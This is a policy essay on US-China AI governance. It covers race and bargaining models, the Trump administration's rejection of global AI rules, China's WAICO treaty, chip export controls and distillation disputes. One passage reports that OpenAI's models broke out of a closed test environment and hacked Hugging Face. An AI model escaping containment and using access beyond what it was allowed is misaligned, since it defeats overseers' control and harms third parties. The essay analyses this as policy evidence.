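The race model is mainly an argument against sharing information about how far each side has come, such as test scores of unreleased models, progress in training, or a project's total computing power. If two close rivals are very hostile to each other, or if a small lead decides the race, this information can lead them to take more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives little reason to oppose sharing safety methods. It assumes that every gain in safety slows a team down and that teams already know how much danger their choices create. It leaves out techniques that let teams take precautions with less delay, and evidence that a hazard is worse than people thought. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing technologies and discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity, and warned that secrecy can get in the way of agreements. *The IAEA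 Solution*, a later model, goes further and makes sharing part of a bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work in return. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the bargain.

Evidence of compliance is different from information about a country's progress in AI, but in practice the two are hard to separate. An inspector might confirm that a data centre has trained no model above an agreed size without reporting how good its existing models are. However, a test of hacking ability, the clearest example of the problem, shows both that a model is dangerous and that its developer is ahead. Two governments would take less risk by sharing how they run such a test than by sharing the scores.

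Even a warning without technical details can reveal information about a laboratory's progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger without revealing anything else. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees a warning may infer that the sender is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads would then stay silent more often.

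In the same model, voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident. The laboratory will then warn only when that protection is worth more to it than the danger from a faster rival. A reward for reporting can undo this, because a laboratory may warn for the money even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents. Ding also found that a confidential channel, used alongside public warnings, can sharply reduce how often a public warning provokes a rival. His model is of companies, but the result is relevant to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up.

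### Where the models fit badly

The tables assume that each government would rather accept the other's terms than have no agreement. That may be false when the dispute is about values. If Beijing considers a standard that permits free political speech worse than no common standard, the 2 in its column should be a 0, and Beijing would not agree to A however patient or transparent the two governments were.

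The second table has a similar problem if a government values being ahead for its own sake. President Trump has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A government that expects to win a race might value open competition at more than 3, and would then see no gain in mutual restraint.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as cheating. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development and cooperating with China to do so, but also for continued limits on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". One side sees the chip limits as compatible with cooperation, and the other sees them as hostile. This dispute supports Fearon's view that much of the real argument in such models lies in defining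 "cooperate" and "defect".

The payoffs may also be too pessimistic. If a cheater's untested model could cause a disaster that harms the cheater as well, cheating alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each side would then want to comply as long as it trusted the other to do so, a game called the stag hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is low, they can't sustain a joint slowdown from an even start. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down together are both stable, so the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make a joint slowdown possible where a threat of punishment can't. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

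Ministries, parties and companies within a state also want different things, so each new offer to a foreign government may require another round of bargaining at home. The discount factor in the formula reflects how much whoever holds office values future benefits, and a president with two years left may care little about a benefit that arrives in ten.

Companies matter most here because they set the pace of AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a calibrated example in which three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow them down. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, but the problem is more general.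 If two presidents promised restraint but left their companies free to race, both could truthfully claim that their states had complied while the danger grew as before.

### Why leaders' agreements lapse

Even when both leaders mean to keep a promise, they need officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the new dialogue between the two countries, argues that neither government has enough of them. In both countries, authority rests mostly with people who don't know how to test frontier models.

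In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre has the deepest expertise but can't stop a model's release. The White House removed the centre's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. Security agencies have more power but mostly deal with networks and foreign threats. One exception is the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024.

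China's foreign ministry represents the country abroad but can't direct the ministries, regulators and armed forces that control AI at home. The closest Chinese counterpart to the American centre is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do.

The main evidence is the first official AI dialogue between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The dialogue did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on the lack of any technical institution with the authority to continue the work, and concludes that a leader's backing without such an institution can open a channel for talks but not create a lasting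 process.

That explanation is plausible but rests on one case, and a new president who disliked his predecessor's policy could also have ended a well-staffed dialogue. Asia Society itself treats mistrust and rivalry as fundamental, and presents weak institutions as the reason moments of goodwill achieve so little. The new dialogue will be a better test. If capacity is the bottleneck, talks that include the testing bodies should achieve more than the Geneva talks did, even if relations stay poor.

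Weak institutions also make violations harder to detect. Inspectors may collect the right records, but a government may take many rounds to recognise a violation if it has no office that can interpret those records and reach its leader. With d = 0.7, a delay of four rounds is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

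## The United States' case against global rules

President Trump's administration denies that any common rule on AI would benefit all rivals, contrary to the usual assumption in models of cooperation. It holds that the United States is winning, that it would lose its lead under global rules, and that governments can deal with the dangers alone or in small groups. A global rule that the United States did not join would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover.

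### The official position in 2025 and 2026

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He also described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

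At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios also argued that AI governance has to fit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". When the Dialogue met in July, the White House sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

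On 1 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. He mentioned cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. Later that month the G7, which includes the United States, called for coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and for advanced economies to harmonise their rules on children's safety, Tanner and colleagues report. So the United States accepts some shared norms, at least where the harm is concrete and few countries are involved.

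Trump returned to the harder line at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). In the same speech, he called the technology amazing but said "we have to be careful" (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

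The Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration, led the UN's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and helped found the network of safety institutes. But it also issued the "diffusion framework", which restricted AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. Kratsios told his Indian audience that Trump had repealed the framework. Friendly governments can now, in principle, buy more American AI technology, although Washington talks to them less about safety.

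### The argument in four premises

No official has published the argument as a formal list, but the speeches and plans support this reconstruction:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage in security and prosperity.
2. Shared rules slow the leader more than its rivals.
3. Rivals would not comply with the rules.
4. Global bodies would use their authority for censorship or political control.

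If all four claims are true, the United States would give up a great deal by joining and get little safety in return. Officials state most of these claims openly, but they more often imply the one about compliance.

### What a lead is worth

Kratsios told the Security Council that AI would define economic growth, national security and global competitiveness. In New Delhi he said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms logged on from abroad. Trump said in September that whoever masters the technology first wins.

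The main objection is that a lead in AI does not protect a country from its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Being ahead of China did not prevent this, and may have made such an event more likely, because the leading developer encounters each new capability first. In September, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the incident that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

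Trump answers that people have predicted disaster before. He told the Assembly that the same people once said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming. Borenstein traced the line to a 2018 UN report, which said the world was 12 years from passing the 1.5-degree warming threshold, not that everyone would die. Even if a climate forecast had failed, that would be weak evidence about AI.

The administration's better answer is that it doubts the risks are large enough to justify global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* identifies this scepticism as one source of its policy. Much of the argument depends on it. If the worst an AI model can do is break into another company's servers, prosecutors and software patches may be enough, and a lead in AI would be a lot to give up for anything more. But if a model could do irreversible damage worldwide, the leading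 country would suffer too, and being first would be worth much less.

The number of users abroad also weakens the case for keeping governance local. More than 750 million people outside the United States use American AI, and most of their governments have little power over the companies that supply it.

### Who slows down

Trump says that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI sector, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg cites Europe as an example. In Brussels in April 2026, he said that the bloc's rules were pushing American companies away and that Europe was falling behind in technology and could not catch up for years.

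Europe is weak evidence for this. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies were already well ahead. Other European rules may have contributed to their lead, but so may differences in investment and computing power.

Suppose an American company could release a new model in January and a Chinese company could match it in July. If both must first spend three months on tests, they release in April and October, and the lead is still six months. If only the American company tests, the lead falls to three months. In this example, the rule shortens the lead only if the rival cheats or is exempt, so the second premise depends heavily on the third.

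A long pause, however, gives the follower time to build up its computing power, as in Gan's model. The administration's worry is therefore a reasonable objection to a freeze on frontier development, but a much less reasonable objection to a common test before release.

Kratsios also objects that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Roytburg similarly argues that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands for testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic support. But a rule can exempt small developers, as Trump's own June order does by applying only to "covered frontier models".

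### Whether rivals would comply

The administration accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, so it has little reason to trust China to keep an agreement. Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Security Council just before the governments spoke in September 2025, acknowledged that countries may not trust each other. He said agreements therefore need technical means of verification, as nuclear agreements did, and that researchers are working on them in software and hardware.

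Kratsios spoke later in the same meeting and did not address the point. But the day before, Trump had announced an effort to use AI verification to end the development of biological and nuclear weapons, though he gave few details, according to The Washington Times (2025). He hoped the UN could play "a constructive role" in it, according to a report of the speech quoted in dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*.

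That proposal is hard to reconcile with a blanket rejection of global rules. It assumes that rivals can keep an agreement if somebody checks, and it gives part of the work to an international body. The fear of cheating is a good reason to refuse a rule that nobody can verify, but not to refuse every rule. The administration has not explained why AI should be harder to check than a laboratory that makes pathogens. It may well be harder in some cases, since a small group can run a copied model almost anywhere, but large training projects need data centres that are difficult to hide.

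### Censorship and control

Kratsios argues that overregulation encourages centralisation and raises the danger of AI serving "tyranny and conquest". The AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, supports cooperation among like-minded nations but says too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also objects to the influence of Chinese companies on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

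The concern has some basis, since a government that adopted a Chinese safety benchmark whole could import its political categories too.

The UN bodies that Washington criticises cannot censor anyone, because nothing they produce on AI is binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states had already agreed on rules and built institutions for dangerous technologies, from nuclear arms to aviation. Kratsios draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history because he thinks fear kept nuclear power from fulfilling its promise. But he is talking about energy and Guterres about weapons, and limits on warheads did not stop countries from building power stations.

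The administration replies that weak international bodies gain power over time. In Kratsios's words, obsessions with risk "become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". This could happen, though a state that stays outside these bodies has less chance to stop it. Axios (2025) raised the more practical concern that the United States may have no part in a global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster.

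The UN's slowness is probably a better reason to distrust it than censorship is, because it would be a problem even if every member meant well. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, observes that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of the telegram, while AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

The administration also does not object to global norms as such. Its July 2025 order on AI exports aims at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, according to CSIS. In other words, it wants norms to spread through sales and bilateral deals, where it has the advantage, rather than through international bodies where it has one vote.

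### Pax Silica, exports and selective deals

The main forum for this approach is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding. At the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. There are now 24 signatories, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles separately. The summit also produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, the pro-growth statement that 34 other countries signed with the United States.

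Pax Silica has a small budget for practical projects. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money would fund a platform to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The platform could make supply chains more secure, but it does not address whether an AI model is safe to release.

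The second part of the offer is the American AI Exports Program, which sells whole packages of technology, from chips to applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents it together with the rejection of global governance, as a route to "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios announced several additions in New Delhi:

- A National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own companies into the American package.
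- Several American development and export agencies, and a new World Bank fund, would help poorer countries pay for it.
- A Tech Prosperity Corps, within the Peace Corps, would send volunteers with technical skills to help put the systems to use.

For a government without data centres or specialists, this may be more attractive than another declaration. It also partly meets the demand for capacity-building. But the buyer gets no say in how the American developer tests its next model.

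The third part is talks with chosen governments on narrow subjects, including the dialogue with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident reporting mechanism to China in the same week that Trump rejected the "globalist scheme".

### A licence in all but name

The US government has done more at home than its speeches abroad suggest. The day after Helberg spoke, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary early access to frontier models. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit requirement. Tanner and colleagues note that the only purpose the order gives for this access is to identify which models it covers.

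On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

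An informal licence can be worse for a company than a formal one. A licensing law would normally set out what a developer must show, how long officials may take and where to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Developers therefore have to guess what might lead to a withdrawal.

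The administration could answer that it objects to global control, not to control by an elected government. That position is consistent and fits Kratsios's view that governance should be local. He also said in New Delhi that regulatory frameworks are necessary to earn the public's trust. But the June episode weakens the premise about speed. If Washington can take a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days without losing the race, the United States should also be able to tolerate a shared rule that causes a similar delay, provided rivals follow it.

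The withdrawal also weakens the export offer. Kratsios had promised partners infrastructure under their own control: "They build it; it's yours." That can be true of a data centre or an open-weight model that the buyer runs itself. But most American frontier models are closed, and customers reach them through the developer. A ministry in Chile that builds its tax service on one now knows that an order from the US Commerce Department could cut off its access. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, wrote on 1 July that the embargo on Anthropic's models "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

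The Pentagon gave foreign buyers another reason to worry when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A European defence ministry could make the same argument against any American supplier of closed models, and add that Washington can put pressure on the supplier.

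So far the effect on allies is hard to measure. The ten new partners joined Pax Silica while the two Anthropic models were still off the market, so the episode did not deter them, although a non-binding declaration commits them to little. Before the General Assembly met in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". Many allies seem to want both American technology and common rules. Their technology purchases over the next few years would be better evidence of lost trust than the declarations they sign.

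### Dissent among companies and in Congress

The strongest opposition to the policy comes from companies whose lead it is supposed to protect. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and for independent evaluators to get complete access to AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Roytburg reports that in the same post, Trump claimed sweeping criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

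Amodei and Altman made their case to the Security Council the day after Trump's speech to the Assembly. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and set up a global system of alerts. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which counts against the argument that American companies can't slow down.

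Other companies disagree. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for AI development, called the fears overblown, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the call for rules. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who supports openness, told the Council that he worries more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's models, the closed models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model.

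These positions partly follow business interests. Strict testing would be easier for Anthropic and OpenAI than for smaller competitors, and a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. But self-interest does not fully explain them, because Anthropic had already lost sales time to one government intervention and was inviting more.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

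| Proposal | Main features | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A federal regulator with evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

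The MONITOR Act would openly require much of what the administration now does informally. It would also give foreign governments a clearer counterpart, because they could see which agency decides and on what grounds. But any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act took effect in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028.

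## China's case for equal voice and access to technology

The Chinese government argues that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that rules made by a few rich countries could keep the others from exercising it. Unlike the US government, it says it wants global rules, provided poorer countries help to write them. The argument appeals to governments that have no data centres or AI developers of their own. It also suits China, which wants more foreign customers for its models and an end to American limits on chip exports.

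### The principles, from 2023 to 2026

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the official text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that all countries have equal rights to AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", which includes one-party states. The principle of sovereignty means that each government decides how AI may operate on its own territory, and the related principle of non-interference means that other states don't try to change that decision. According to the Global Times article *It is crucial to implement Global AI Governance Initiative*, China therefore opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or endanger another state's sovereignty.

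Governments disagree about what counts as foreign manipulation, though few would defend it. If an American chatbot gave a frank answer about Tiananmen, Washington would call it free speech, while Beijing might call it interference.

China also treats development as a right. This could mean that nobody may block a country's progress, or that countries with the technology must help those without it. The Initiative contains both ideas. It objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which describes American export controls without naming them, and it calls for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms. A duty to help is much more demanding than a duty not to block, since somebody would have to decide which countries must help which others, and with what.

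The Chinese Consulate in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security" and supports tests and rules that vary with a system's risk. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* found that this safety language mirrored British and American proposals on model evaluations, while China also used the Initiative to protect its own access to AI.

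In July 2025 the Chinese government added a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. A closed model fails the first condition because its developer can refuse customers, and an AI chip fails both. The phrase therefore makes more sense as a demand about how countries should treat AI than as a description of it.

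China's position on the UN has been less constant. The 2023 Initiative supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution for AI. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, so this fits the demand for an equal voice. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked governments only to "recognize the important role" of the UN. This is weaker than calling the UN's role central, and it leaves room for other institutions, such as the one China had founded in Shanghai the day before the speech.

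In the same speech, Xi called for a global governance framework "at an early date" and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) sees a broader change in Chinese diplomacy, from concentrating on infrastructure and related technical standards to also trying to reshape norms and institutions.

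### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation, known as WAICO, on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN agency, so the General Assembly has no authority over it.

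Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the founding agreement article by article. Its main provisions are these:

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Functions | Matching members' needs with suppliers, building capacity, aligning governance rules and technical standards, supporting open-source AI |
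| Organs | A Council of member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Decisions | By consensus; if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Money | Yearly contributions from members, approved gifts from governments, companies and individuals, and income from projects |
| Joining and leaving | Any state may apply to the Council; a member must give at least a year's notice to leave |
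| Start | After three states have ratified |

Nothing in this list allows the organisation to inspect a developer, stop a model's release or punish a member. The power to align rules could still become important. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day issue binding principles without a new treaty, though no member has yet tested this.

The organization can start with three members, in which case two would form a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. With 29 members, 20 would form a quorum, and if all 20 voted, 14 could pass a decision. The more realistic problem is that the first three states could settle the budget rules and working methods before the rest had ratified. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).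 China was the first to do so, and two more ratifications were still needed.

The 29 countries that signed in July included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten from Africa and twelve from Asia, according to *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (TNW, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam followed at the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

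The United States, all the EU states, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand stayed out of WAICO, as did India, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, attributes India's absence to its hostility to Pakistan, a founding member, and its interest in European regulation. He was surprised that only 10 of 55 African states had signed, given China's influence there. The July additions raised that number to 13.

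A country can sign the Shanghai agreement without taking China's side, because a government that needs chips, models and training has good reason to get them from both China and the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in late June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), five other former Soviet republics signed alongside Kazakhstan.

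### What members get, and what they promise

Chinese officials present the organisation as an answer to developing countries' demands. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it a major step in responding to the Global South and said China had always favoured AI governance within the UN framework, according to the investment platform Webull (2026). An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more reserved, saying China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

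Xi made the most concrete offers in his speech. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. If China divided the training places evenly among the 118 countries that Camelli and de Mooij count outside existing AI initiatives, each would get about eight a year. That could help a ministry with no specialists, but it would not be enough to staff a testing institute, and a short seminar would not train anyone to run one.

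These are also China's own promises, which it could have made without a new organisation. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describes WAICO as a container for activities that China already runs with individual countries. She still thinks it could attract members, partly because American policy has become hard to predict.

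Critics also disagree about whether the lack of commitments makes the organisation harmless. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues in the same collection that institutions shape practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. China could spread state control of information this way without binding rules. Hárs adds that the statements about WAICO did not cover human rights. But Caster also says China's leadership has so far been more aspiration than impact. Officials who attend a Chinese seminar may also keep the technical lessons and ignore the politics.

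A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, proposes a stronger version of WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, and compares the need for it to the one that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body would address the complaint about weak commitments, but it would conflict with the principle that attracts many members. Governments that join because they don't want others to judge their AI policy are unlikely to welcome inspectors.

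WAICO does involve few commitments, but so do several Western forums. Under the G7's reporting framework, for example, companies are asked only to answer truthfully. WAICO's main purpose is development, so it is fairer to judge it by whether members gain skills and computing power they would otherwise lack. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up.

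### When a safety rule denies technology

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, signed the WAICO agreement in July. In September he gave the UN Security Council the warning, already quoted, that safety measures must not deny countries technology. The argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. The same chips and models can serve peaceful and harmful purposes.
2. The countries that produce them decide which foreign buyers are safe.
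3. Those countries also compete with some of the buyers.
4. They can therefore protect their lead while claiming to protect the public.

Pakistan's experience with nuclear technology supports both sides of the debate over access to technology. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and supplier countries have restricted its nuclear imports for decades. These controls limited peaceful trade, but the suppliers had good reason to worry, since Pakistan built a bomb.

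A risk can be real even if a supplier has a selfish motive for citing it. The argument is strongest against rules that depend on who the buyer is, because a supplier can apply them to rivals and exempt its friends. It is weaker against a rule that every developer must test new models for help with biological weapons, since American and Chinese companies would face the same test. Even then, a small laboratory in Lahore would find it harder than Google to pay for the test. Governments could meet this objection by helping poorer countries with testing, which would make capacity-building part of a safety agreement instead of an alternative to it.

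Some Chinese commentators go further and describe the whole American approach as exclusionary. A Chinese research institute cited in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open, inclusive path led by China with an American path of export controls and small blocs. The contrast leaves out the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington hopes to spread its technology widely, though on terms it sets and not to China.

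### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse or attach conditions. American officials reason that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, that China can't yet make enough of its own, and that stronger Chinese models could help its armed forces and hackers.

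Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes how blanket restrictions gave way to selective approval. In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies reportedly had permission to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Under US regulations from January, the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by late May.

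Trump attributed the delay to China, saying it had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University blames the conditions, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access and would have required China to accept American authority over the supply chain. Both explanations may be right. Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, so Beijing had an industry to protect as well as a security concern.

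The revenue share weakens the American case, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous. The better defence is that the H200 is a second-tier product, so selling it earns money while keeping China behind. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, which is an argument for keeping a lead over a rival. Beijing is therefore right that the controls are about more than safety, although a government may reasonably refuse to strengthen a rival's armed forces.

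The United States tightened the rules again on 19 November. Data centres now need licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had used foreign data centres to reach Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

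Chip controls make a safety agreement harder to reach. To show that it was respecting a limit on training, China might have to reveal how many chips it has and where they are. American officials could use the same information to find gaps in their controls. Washington could promise not to use it that way, but China would have little reason to trust the promise while the controls keep tightening.

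### The distillation accusations

Distillation is a way of training one model on another's outputs. A company puts many questions to another company's stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can give its model abilities that cost the other company far more to develop.

The White House made its first formal complaint before the May summit, when it accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models in a memorandum. The memorandum also called for companies and government agencies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to Fudan University. On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Xi arrived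 in Washington later that month.

Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. Their defense therefore addresses the method but not the violation of the companies' terms of service. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several. If they are right, stopping it would slow Chinese companies less than Washington hopes.

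The dispute also affects joint testing, because an evaluator has to put many questions to a model and record the answers, which is also the first step in distillation. An American company that fears copying will hesitate to give a Chinese institute the access it needs for a thorough test. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk of copying but make rare failures easier to miss.

### Open-weight models as a disputed norm

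Chinese officials present open models as China's main contribution to equal access. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Most of these models are open-weight, and their developers usually don't release the full training data. A university in Kenya can download such a model, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own machines without asking a foreign company.

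Openness clearly benefits users, including those in rich countries. In July, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself when closed American models refused to help. The United States also encourages open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of 2025.

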